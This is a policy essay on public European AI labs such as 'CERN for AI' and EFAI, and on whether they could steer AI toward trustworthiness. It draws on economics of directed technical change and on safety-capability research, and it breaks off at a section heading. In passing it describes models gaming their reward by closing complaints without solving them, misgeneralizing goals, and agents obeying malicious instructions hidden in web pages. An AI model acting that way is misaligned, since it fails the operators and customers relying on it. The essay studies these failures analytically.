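# Steering AI Development Toward Trustworthy and Ethically Aligned Systems Through Public Institutions: The Case and Its Limits

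## Government-backed AI labs: the proposal and its forms

A government-backed AI lab is a research organisation, of any legal form, that gets at least part of its money, computing power or mandate from governments. Public institutes have studied artificial intelligence for decades, but some governments and researchers now want a more ambitious public lab that would change what the leading AI companies build. They hope this would make AI more trustworthy, meaning lawful, ethical and robust, with evidence that others can check. They also hope it would align AI better with ethical aims, so that systems pursue the goals people give them and those goals are acceptable. In Europe the idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which comes closer to such a lab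 than anything European governments had agreed on before.

### How general-purpose models are made

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from translation to programming, without separate training for each. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, often with images and sound, and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This first stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

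A second stage, post-training, adjusts the model's behaviour. People write sample answers for the model to imitate or rate the answers it gives, and the developer changes the weights to make preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, such as programming exercises that software can check, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Many decisions that affect trustworthiness are made at this stage, because the developer chooses what to reward. An outside institution that wants models to behave differently has to influence those choices.

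Both stages consume compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, which engineers count in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The largest training run of 2023 used roughly ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010, according to *CERN for AI*, a September 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. More compute lets researchers train bigger models on more data. It also lets them run more experiments at once, which matters a good deal to a lab that wants to test new safety methods as well as build products.

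The finished model is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings. Someone using the model through the company's online interface can only send requests and read the replies. Some developers publish their weights, but others guard them as their most valuable secret, which limits outside researchers to the interface.

In late 2026, companies lead AI development, and no public institution trains a top-tier model. The most capable publicly available models come from three frontier labs (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models): OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers are some months behind. Europe's best-known contender, the French company Mistral AI, is also private.

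### Five public roles

Governments can enter this field in at least five ways. Political speeches about a "public AI lab" often conflate them, although they require different staff and budgets and give governments different kinds of power over companies.

The most visible activity of a government-backed lab is training models. In ALT-EDIC, a European consortium, 16 EU member states set out to train language models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues thought the effort, with a budget below 100 million euros for all 16 participants, was far too small to produce a competitive general-purpose system. A public model is one that a government-backed lab builds and offers for general use.

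A public body can also do research without offering any model to the public, as Inria, the French public institute for computer science, does. In mid-2026 DW reported that Inria and the German research centre DFKI were about to sign an agreement for a Franco-German AI centre, which would begin operating by the last quarter of the year.

A third role is testing companies' models. The usual example is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests some models before their public release. Its early reputation owed much to recruitment. Juijn and colleagues credit the hiring of established researchers such as Geoffrey Irving with drawing other technical staff into government.

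Other agencies pay outside researchers. The German federal innovation agency SPRIND wants new competitors in frontier AI and has invited teams to "leapfrog the state of the art" by building their own labs. Its Next Frontier AI challenge has 125 million euros for up to ten teams, and the agency hopes it will produce as many as three new European frontier labs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is instead looking for a safety method. It put 59 million pounds into Safeguarded AI, a programme to find systems that mathematically cannot act outside specified limits.

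Finally, governments supply compute. The EU and its partner countries buy and operate supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of these, JUPITER, was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). The European Commission has offered the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year to train a frontier model. A supplier of compute has little say over what its users build unless it attaches conditions. A testing institute, by contrast, works directly with the companies' models but builds nothing itself.

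### How the European proposal developed

The name "CERN for AI" predates ChatGPT. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, campaigned for years for a large shared research effort under that name, which it also called an "AI moonshot". In a 2021 interview, recalled in The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, Jörg Bienert, then head of the German AI Association, used the phrase and expressed concern about Europe's dependence on American models. In March 2024 the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism proposed a narrower "CERN for AI in Science" for scientists who use AI in their own disciplines. Andrea Renda, research director at the Brussels think tank CEPS, then tried to combine the CLAIRE plan, the Scientific Advice Mechanism's plan and a proposed fund for public digital infrastructure into one large initiative for trustworthy AI. He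 wrote that competitiveness and technological sovereignty had by then become major priorities for EU leaders.

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea while seeking a second term as European Commission president. In her political guidelines, she promised a European AI Research Council, modelled on CERN, to "pool all of our resources". Her stated goal was global leadership in AI innovation. She did not say what the council would do, who would run it or whether it would train models.

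CFG tried to fill in the blanks. Juijn and colleagues wanted the new institution to make trustworthy AI its core mission, and they treated trustworthiness as an unsolved scientific problem. They advised against a race with American companies on the companies' own terms. The lab would instead run between three and ten research programmes on approaches that industry neglects. They gave four illustrations:

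- neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit logical rules;
- systems with mathematical guarantees, as in ARIA's programme;
- "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour is easier to predict;
- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal components of a trained network do.

The lab could still train conventional large models, partly for income and partly for engineering experience. The researchers would work in one central hub, with the chips on one to five separate campuses. Sensitive work would have stricter security than the rest. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over three years.

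In early 2025 CFG published a second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), which took most of its organisational ideas from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, and comparatively few from CERN. ARPA gives individual programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue a hard problem for a fixed time, mostly through outside teams. In the CFG version, a candidate director would spend three months defending a plan before leaders and independent experts. An approved programme would run for five to seven years. Open work would go to networks of universities and companies across Europe, while work that is sensitive or needs one team to stay together for years would stay in-house.

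This blueprint has two provisions to protect the founding aim. At least a quarter of all compute and staff spending would go to basic research on interpretability, reliability and similar problems, because Petropoulos and colleagues expected money to shift toward quick applications otherwise. A board of member countries would have final control, advised by two independent expert boards, one of which would check whether the work fits the mission. The first members would be EU countries, associated countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The blueprint recommends the legal form of a Joint Undertaking under EU law, which EuroHPC already has.

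The CFG institution would take on nearly all of the five roles. It would train models, do research, fund outside teams and rent out spare computing capacity. The 2024 report also gives it a unit, modelled partly on the British institute, to assess the risks of frontier models and pass warnings to governments. This breadth is attractive in principle, but it would require one new organisation to develop several quite different kinds of expertise at once.

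At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros, including a 20-billion-euro fund for very large computing centres called "AI gigafactories" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). She recalled her "CERN of AI" in the same speech. But she said AI differed from physics because the private sector had to be "fully involved" in the gigafactories and the project needed more capital (quoted in MediaPost, *EU Commission Launches InvestAI Initiative, Urges Open-Source Approach*). Within seven months, she had gone from applying the CERN comparison to a research council to applying it to an investment programme for data centres. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of EU spending on AI, places the summit within a wider change in the language of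 European AI policy, from ethics and rights to sovereignty.

In November 2025 the Commission revived the research council in a much smaller form, as a pilot called RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe). Its budget was 107 million euros, about one three-hundredth of what CFG had asked for. RAISE coordinates and funds existing research groups rather than training a frontier model.

That same month France, Germany and the Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative, which was closer to CFG's idea. Its sponsors planned a non-profit lab with public and private backers, and promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the announcement, quotes the aim of building models that are "more reliable" as well as more capable, and "more aligned with our values, more complementary to humans' skills". Private capital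 would take over projects once they had matured. CFG welcomed the plan and saw in it a division of labour in which gigafactories would provide the chips, RAISE would support the wider research community, and the new lab would do the work that needs careful institutional oversight. CFG also thought "reliable" was too vague to guide the lab's work, and urged the founders to write interpretability, robustness and human agency into the mission.

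In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that thirty leading researchers supported the EU's planned frontier AI lab, which was due to launch in late March. MLex reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the early research priorities were reinforcement learning, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for machines in the physical world, and "world models", which are systems that learn how surroundings change over time and in response to actions. All four are mainstream ways of making AI more capable. Any of them could also help make AI more reliable, but none is a safety programme in itself.

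The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an analyst's entry in its policy database dated July 2026, describes the initiative differently. It presents a Commission scheme that coordinates research, computing centres and companies, and builds safety testing and benchmarks into the development of advanced models. The entry calls the initiative a "coordination mechanism" and does not mention a separate lab. Perhaps the Commission and the two governments used the same name for two different things. The entry is the clearest statement connecting the initiative with safety testing, but it is an outside summary and cannot bind the founders.

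### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI, which is very probably the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name, formally launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, about eight months after the late-March date. The two have the same principal sponsors and non-profit form, and their research agendas overlap. EFAI's founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

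The EFAI lab's initial funding exceeds one billion euros, and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Most of the cash therefore seems to be private, and the governments' main contribution seems to be time on their machines. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts that contribution at 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) running day and night. That figure is uncertain because the text is an automated digest of another outlet's story.

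Le Fil IA reports that the lab will study new AI architectures, meaning designs unlike those of today's leading models, such as models of the physical world. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the seven countries' venture as a collaboration to foster European startups. The two accounts are compatible, because the November 2025 plan already included incubating companies at the lab and then handing them to private investors.

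Trustworthiness is less clearly one of the lab's aims. The headline of the Élysée's announcement gives the purpose as advancing European research in "sovereign AI", and Telecompaper describes the lab as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Neither the headline nor these press summaries list safety or trustworthiness among the aims, whereas a year earlier the sponsors' description of the project included reliability and "our values". Headlines are weak evidence of a mandate, and the lab's statutes, its first research programme and the conditions on its public compute will be better evidence. New architectures could also help, since some neglected designs might be easier to trust, which is why Juijn and colleagues wanted public money for them. But they proposed to choose designs for that reason, and a lab that chooses them for speed, cost or independence from American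 suppliers may well end up with different ones.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Supporters of a CERN for AI have different institutions in mind. CFG proposes a European AI developer that would pool member countries' resources, build its own systems and invite private partners in on terms set by the members. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who commented on CFG's blueprint, favors a more global version in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian effort to develop AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, considers the possibility that a CERN for AI might act as a broker and obtain access to models for its members.

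Each version would have a different relationship with the frontier labs. CFG's developer would be separate from the companies and could influence them only if they copied its methods, lost customers to it or faced rules based on its findings. Brundage's version would include the companies, so safety decisions could apply directly to the leading models. But the companies would have to agree to join, and a company that is ahead has obvious reasons to refuse. A broker may not need a frontier model or tens of billions of euros, but it does need something to bargain with.

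The comparison with CERN best supports the case for countries pooling money. Particle accelerators cost more than one European country could comfortably pay, and Juijn and colleagues make the same argument about frontier AI. CERN's founders also hoped to stop European scientists from moving to America after the Second World War, a worry that AI researchers in Europe would recognise. CFG points out that CERN has over 20 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, which is decent evidence that governments can share a scientific facility for decades without dividing it along national lines. CERN also produced useful things that nobody had commissioned, most notably the World Wide Web.

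In other respects, a public AI lab would be quite unlike CERN. CERN sells nothing and has no commercial competitors, while a public AI lab would compete with the world's richest companies for the same small pool of people. CERN can publish what it learns about particles, but Petropoulos and colleagues expect some AI research to have military or criminal uses. They would keep that research in secure facilities, away from most outside partners, and stop releasing model weights openly once the models became dangerous enough. CERN also has an unusual degree of political independence, which would be harder to secure for a technology that governments regard as strategic.

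For steering AI, the most important difference between CERN and a public AI lab is that CERN has an accelerator nobody else can match. Physicists who want to study collisions at the highest energies have to use it, so CERN's decisions shape the whole field. AI companies already own larger computing clusters than any public body in Europe, and they can carry on without a public lab.

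## What it means to steer AI toward trustworthiness

*How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), the press release for the Center for Future Generations' first report on a CERN for AI, quotes the center's advanced AI director, Max Reddel, calling the project a crucial step to "steer the trajectory of AI development towards more trustworthy and ethically aligned systems". He mentions this aim last, after Europe's economy and its security and geopolitical standing. "Trustworthy" is a term of European policy and "aligned" a term of AI research, but "steer" has no settled meaning in either field, although the case for a public lab depends on it most.

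### Trustworthy AI in European policy

The European meaning of "trustworthy" AI dates from April 2019, when a group of experts convened by the Commission presented its guidelines, after an earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) define such AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness applies both to the technology and to the social setting where people use it. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as would a system that reliably but illegally copied people's private photographs.

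The experts turned the three conditions into seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control, for instance by approving each action or by supervising the system and stepping in.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, secure and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data, check its quality and give access only to people with a legitimate reason.
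- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do, and they can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
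- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

Only some of these requirements are properties of a model. A research lab can work on accuracy or resistance to attack in its own experiments, but redress depends on the bank or hospital that uses the system, and ultimately on the courts. Some requirements also conflict. An auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a lending model treats ethnic groups equally, but privacy rules may discourage the lender from recording it. A lab that promises "trustworthy AI" therefore has to say which requirements it will work on and what it will do when they conflict.

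The guidelines also predate ChatGPT by more than three years. Checking fairness or legality is easier when a system has one purpose. People may use the same general-purpose model to draft wills and screen job applicants, and its developer may not know about either use.

Another weakness is the reliance on self-assessment. The accountability requirement includes auditability, but the practical tool that followed in July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, is a checklist that developers and users of AI fill in themselves. It can help a careful company find gaps in its work, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the company's answers. The definition of trustworthy AI should therefore also require evidence that others can check.

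### Alignment, and how it differs

AI researchers usually mean something narrower by alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how well an AI system follows its operators' goals, without misinterpretation or unintended consequences. This is hard because instructions are incomplete, and a system that maximises only what its designer wrote down may push whatever the designer left out to an extreme. For example, a customer-service model rewarded only for closing complaints quickly may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

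Ren and colleagues also describe "goal misgeneralization", in which a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but applies them to the wrong goal. An office agent that always found the right contract in the same folder during training might keep taking whatever is in that folder after the company reorganises its files. It would then competently open, read and summarise the wrong contract.

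All of this concerns whether a system does what its operators want, not whether their aims are ethical. A security service, for example, could train a model to identify political dissidents from private messages. If the model did exactly what the service asked, with few errors and no side effects, it would be robust and aligned in the technical sense. It would also be unethical, and unlawful wherever the law protects private messages. Better alignment would make matters worse, because a model that did the job less well would miss more dissidents. "Ethically aligned" adds the condition that the operators' aims are acceptable. Someone then has to decide which aims are acceptable, and that is partly a political question.

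Asking users to rate more answers does not settle which values an AI system should follow. Ren and colleagues describe critics' argument that developers reduce human values to business customers' preferences about code, summaries and copy-editing. Preferences are also an unreliable guide to values. People's behaviour may reflect misinformation or addiction, their stated preferences can change with the wording of the question, and nobody can compute what they would want if fully informed. Researchers therefore treat machine ethics, which concerns whether a system's behaviour is morally acceptable, as separate from alignment.

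Suppose a company trains an honest and careful model but keeps the weights secret, publishes only its own test results and turns away outside examiners. A hospital considering buying the model cannot distinguish it from one that behaves well only on the company's tests. The model may be aligned, even ethically aligned, but the hospital has poor grounds for trusting it. Further training would not change that, but independent testing or better ways of inspecting the model's internal workings might.

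A public institution could therefore make AI more trustworthy by giving buyers and regulators evidence they currently lack, without changing how any model behaves. It could also improve models in ways that nobody outside the company that built them can confirm.

### Steering as a difference

Steering AI means changing which kinds of AI people develop and use, compared with what would have happened anyway. That comparison is hard to make. If a public lab publishes a method for reducing errors and a company's next model makes half as many errors as its last, the lab may deserve most of the credit or none of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab, so an evaluator has to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as the company's earlier research plans or the progress of rivals that did not use the method.

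This definition excludes several things that politicians often mention alongside steering. A lab that makes training cheaper for everyone speeds up AI development, but does not steer it if companies just build the same models sooner. Regulation is a means of steering that may or may not work. A rule changes what companies build if it makes them fix a problem they would have ignored, but one that codifies their existing practice mostly prevents them from getting worse. "Sovereign AI", the aim in the Élysée's headline for EFAI, concerns who builds and controls the technology, so a European model with the same design and faults as an American one could fully satisfy it.

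Offering one more product doesn't count for much by itself either. Suppose a public lab builds a model that is more reliable and easier to inspect than any commercial rival, and no company copies it. The model's users benefit, and the benefit could be considerable if they are doctors or judges, whose errors are unusually harmful. But everyone else keeps using the same commercial models. The lab has provided a good public service, but its effect on the direction of AI is only about as large as the model's share of use.

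Now suppose the lab invents a safety method and every leading company adopts it, but one of them would have found the same method six months later and its rivals would have followed. The lab's influence is six months of safer models, though headlines would probably credit it with transforming the industry. Its contribution could last longer only if companies made decisions in those months that were hard to reverse, such as the design of a product on which thousands of businesses then built their own software.

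A harder case is a safety method from an outside lab that companies adopt only because it also makes their models more useful. They would adopt it quickly and without government pressure. But because the method is useful, companies were probably already looking for something similar, so the lab may have sped up its arrival by less than it appears. The lab has also helped them make more capable products. Its work counts as steering if safety improved more than it would have if the companies had made their models equally useful in their ordinary way.

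### A rough sum

A simple formula makes these comparisons more concrete:

influence = share of AI use affected × reduction in failures × months gained

"Share" means the proportion of all AI use that changes. "Reduction in failures" is how much lower the failure rate is than in the systems people would otherwise have used. "Months gained" is how many months earlier the improvement arrives than it otherwise would have. The invented figures below compare a safety method that companies adopt widely with a much safer public model that few people use.

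| | Safety method | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use affected | 60% | 0.5% |
| Reduction in failures | 10% | 50% |
| Months gained | 12 | 36 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.09 |

If AI use and failures were spread evenly, a score of 1 would equal removing every AI failure in the world for one month. The method's score of 0.72 would equal removing them for about three weeks, and the public model's 0.09 for a little under three days. The method scores eight times as high, even though the model is five times as effective for each user and its advantage lasts three times as long.

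The result depends heavily on uptake. The public model would match the method's score if it accounted for 4 per cent of all use, and the method's score would fall to the model's if the method reached only 7.5 per cent of use. The method's score would also halve, to 0.36, if a company would otherwise have found it after six months instead of twelve. A plan for a public lab that gives a budget and a research agenda but doesn't estimate who will use the results omits the most important number.

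The sum counts a wrong restaurant recommendation and a wrong drug dose as one failure each, with no extra weight for a rare disaster. It leaves out cost and the chance that the research fails. It also leaves out the value of evidence, so a testing method that lets hospitals identify the safest existing model adds nothing to the sum until they switch to it. Because AI use is growing, a month gained in 2028 may cover far more activity than a month gained in 2027.

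The formula's most serious omission is any capability that the lab speeds up. Suppose the safety method also makes products more useful, so people use them 15 per cent more. Each task fails 10 per cent less often, but 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035, so total failures in those products rise by 3.5 per cent, while the formula still gives 0.72. Some of the extra failures will replace mistakes that people would have made on their own, so the increase may not cause net harm. But if the method also brings forward a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, the rest of society has less time to prepare. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. A full account would subtract that damage, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

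### Why research goes where it does

To change the direction of research, a government needs some idea of what determines it. Economists who study directed technical change treat it as a choice that responds to profit. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to climate policy. In its model, an economy can produce goods with "clean" inputs or "dirty" ones that damage the environment, and scientists choose which kind to improve. Each success raises the quality of an existing machine by a fixed proportion, so a scientist in the more advanced sector starts from a higher base.

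The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is then:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

c stands for clean and d for dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, and η is the chance that a project succeeds. The next term is the price effect. The less developed sector produces less, so the price of its output, p, is higher, which attracts scientists. L is the number of workers in each sector, which sets the size of the market for new machines. A is the average quality of the sector's existing machines. The exponent contains α, the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production.

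Which of these forces is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and market size and past knowledge together outweigh the price effect. Dirty technology starts ahead, so all the research goes into it, which puts it further ahead. Clean technology never improves, even if clean research is just as likely to succeed. Without intervention, the damage eventually becomes irreversible.

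In this model, a government can sometimes fix the problem with a temporary subsidy. The subsidy makes clean research more profitable, so scientists move to it and clean technology starts to catch up. Once clean technology is good enough, research on it is profitable without the subsidy and the government can stop. The later the subsidy starts, the longer it has to last. In a simplified example, dirty technology is four times as advanced as clean technology, and a year of research improves the chosen technology by 10 per cent while the other stands still. Clean technology then needs about 15 years of support to draw level. If the government waits five years before starting, the gap grows to 6.4 times and the catch-up takes about 20 years.

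A temporary subsidy has a permanent effect on the environment only if the inputs are strong substitutes, which in the model means that ε is at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy moves researchers to the clean sector, but dirty production keeps growing because progress in that sector makes the whole economy richer and raises the price of dirty inputs, so preventing disaster requires permanent policy. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements and producers need both. A temporary subsidy then has no effect on where scientists work in the long run, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

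There is good evidence that money can redirect research. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on air conditioners, which found that manufacturers' innovations made the machines cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, reviewed the later literature and found ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as fuel prices. These findings are weaker evidence of how large or lasting a redirection a government could achieve in AI.

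Juijn and colleagues argue that AI companies mostly copy each other's strategies, along what they call "the path of least resistance", and are unlikely to reach truly trustworthy AI that way. The theory does help explain this copying. Companies could behave this way without being timid or short-sighted, because they already have large markets for today's kind of model, years of engineering experience with it, and software that suits it. A different design that is easier to verify would have to compete with all of that from the start, even if it were better in the long run.

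### What governments can know

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) extends the argument beyond energy and gives five reasons why a market might send research in the wrong direction. Some technologies harm people who are not party to the sale. Others attract too much research because firms can charge a high markup on them, which appears to favor cures over prevention in medicine. Researchers may pursue a goal because their profession admires it, and Acemoglu suggests that AI researchers' wish to match human performance has pulled the field toward automation and away from tools that help people work. Markets also ignore effects on inequality, and firms may fail to coordinate on a better approach that none of them would adopt alone.

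Acemoglu concentrates on harm to outsiders and on markups because economists can, in principle, measure both. Correcting them does not require officials to understand technology better than companies do. It is much harder to tell whether a popular line of research is a fad, or whether an untried alternative would do better. He thinks competing companies and scientists are best placed to try new methods, and cites many failed government attempts to pick winners. He also cites evidence that American defence research contracts produced more successful innovations when they gave open-ended support for new areas than when officials specified the work, as was traditional.

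This is a difficulty for the European proposal, because CFG's claim that companies are all making the same bet concerns fashion and coordination, the problems Acemoglu considers hardest for a government to diagnose. The plan to fund three to ten different programmes is a sensible response, since the lab would not have to know in advance which one was right, but it would still have to choose the programmes and recognise when they failed. The argument from harm to outsiders is stronger. If an AI system helps a criminal empty a stranger's bank account, the loss falls on someone who never bought the system, and its developer may have little commercial reason to prevent it.

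### Where the energy comparison breaks down

Solar power can replace coal because both produce electricity, but most AI safety work does not replace AI systems. A tool for inspecting a neural network is useful only if there is a network to inspect, and a method for making an agent refuse malicious instructions is part of the agent. In the terms of the 2012 model, these look more like complements than substitutes, and temporary subsidies work worst for complements.

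The same model is more encouraging when two technologies are complements, because research then moves to whichever one is lagging and holding back the other. Something similar probably happens with the kinds of safety that customers notice. A company cannot sell many office agents if they keep deleting files, so it pays its own researchers to fix the problem. Public money would add little there, but it would add more where failures harm people other than the customer, or are too rare for customers to notice before they buy. In those areas there is no reason to expect companies to continue the work when the grant ends, although they would keep any published knowledge.

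Alternative designs fit the energy model better. If researchers could build a system with mathematical guarantees that did the same jobs as a conventional model at a similar price, buyers could switch, and a period of public funding might start a lasting change. This is the most optimistic case for EFAI's interest in new architectures. However, the new design would have to come close to commercial models, which are improving quickly, and the theory implies that the further behind it is, the more support it would need.

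Governments also cannot tax AI's harms as they tax carbon, because no unit comparable to a tonne of emissions covers fraud, discrimination and loss of control over AI agents. This matters because Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best climate policy combines a carbon tax, which reduces current pollution, with research subsidies, which change future technology. A public lab corresponds roughly to the subsidy. Liability or legal duties would have to reduce current harms in place of the tax.

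The climate model also doesn't match AI because its basic version assumes that progress in dirty technology does nothing for clean technology, and vice versa. In AI, the same discovery often helps with both safety and capability.

### Changing the order of inventions

Directed technical change explains why some technologies advance faster than others, while differential technology development concerns which ones should. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments, philanthropists and companies should influence the relative timing of inventions to reduce a particular risk. Delaying technologies that increase the risk and bringing forward those that reduce it may help.

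*Differential Technology Development* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the concept and illustrates it with two alternative histories. Had vaccines come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas. Had space rockets come before nuclear weapons, people might have been living on other planets by the time anyone could start a nuclear war, which would make human extinction less likely. In both cases, the inventions are the same as in real history, but developing them in a different order reduces the danger.

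Risk-reducing technologies come in several kinds. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant or as methods that make AI agents harder to hijack do for AI. A defensive technology protects people from the harm without changing its source, such as software that finds and repairs security holes before attackers can use an AI system to exploit them. A substitute does the same job with less risk. The "bounded" and mathematically guaranteed systems on CFG's list would be substitutes if they worked well enough.

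Defensive technology deserves more attention in plans for a public lab, because it can work even if the frontier labs ignore it. The lab would need hospitals, banks and software maintainers to adopt its tools, and many of them would have good reasons to. Using these tools would reduce the harm from AI but would not, strictly speaking, steer AI itself.

Sandberg also finds that outright bans on technologies tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and portable, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The American government's attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s ran into trouble partly because code is easy to copy. Frontier AI has features of both groups. Training requires enormous data centres, but the finished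 weights are a file, and the commercial incentives are very strong. A research lab cannot delay anyone, so it can contribute only by developing the safer technologies sooner.

Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives. They conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". An earlier version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is relevant to Europe, which would be starting long after the frontier labs.

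### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Differential development assumes that a lab can advance safety more than capability. Critics often object that it can't, because nearly everything that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. If so, a public safety lab would contribute to the race for more capable AI just as other labs do, despite its better intentions.

Ren and colleagues tested part of this objection. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which combined its results on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, medical knowledge and similar skills. The score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models' results. They then ranked the models by this score and by various tests that researchers describe as measures of safety, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, with 100 per cent meaning identical rankings.

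Scores on MT-Bench, an alignment test in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, showed 78.7 per cent agreement with the combined capability score. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the figure was 62.1 per cent. The ordinary capability tests agreed with one another at an average of 67.5 per cent, though this comparison is a little unfair because a test usually agrees better with a combined score than with another single test. Even so, the alignment scores tracked capability fairly clearly, and the amount of compute used in training predicted them about as well as the capability score did. A company could do well on these tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

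Their results show that some popular tests do not distinguish safety from capability, but not that the two are inseparable. The correlation is across existing models, and a new method could still improve one without the other. Ren and colleagues say that some methods have already made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. They also found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of capability, so researchers have to measure the correlation.

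The models in that study date from 2024 and earlier. More recent evidence concerns AI agents. A July review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), found that improvements in agents' capability and safety were only partly correlated. An agent may be very good at using tools and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Safety-specific training reduced such weaknesses substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. So, at least for this kind of failure, a lab that concentrates on safety can add to what general capability gains achieve.

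*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives a workable rule for the cases in between. Safety researchers should try to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on the problem it is meant to solve. A method that halves the rate at which agents obey hidden instructions and leaves their other test results unchanged is a good candidate for public money. One that produces the same improvement by making the model better at everything needs a stronger justification, because companies would probably have pursued it anyway. EFAI could apply this rule by publishing both measurements for each method it develops.

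Under this rule, the clearest examples of steering are methods that improve safety without improving capability, but companies have the least commercial reason to adopt them. Many of these methods also require the developer to give up some money, speed or capability. A public lab that picks projects for easy adoption will drift toward work that industry would have done anyway, while a lab that picks them for their difference from industry's work may produce excellent methods that nobody uses.

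## The argument for a public lab, premise by premise

Of the reasons that Juijn and colleagues gave for building a CERN for AI, only trustworthiness requires a lab to steer the technology. That part of their case depends on five premises:

1. Making advanced AI trustworthy is an unsolved scientific problem.
2. Competing companies will neglect this problem or all make similar bets on it.
3. Regulation alone is too slow and too territorial to make up for that.
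4. A public lab would pursue the neglected directions, openly and accountably.
5. Others will take up what it finds.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone had already solved the problem, governments could just require companies to use the solution. If companies were already exploring every promising approach, public money would pay for work they were doing anyway. If a law could make them explore those approaches in time, a public lab would be an expensive substitute for the law. And a lab that did the same work as everyone else, or whose work nobody used, would change nothing.

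### An unsolved scientific problem

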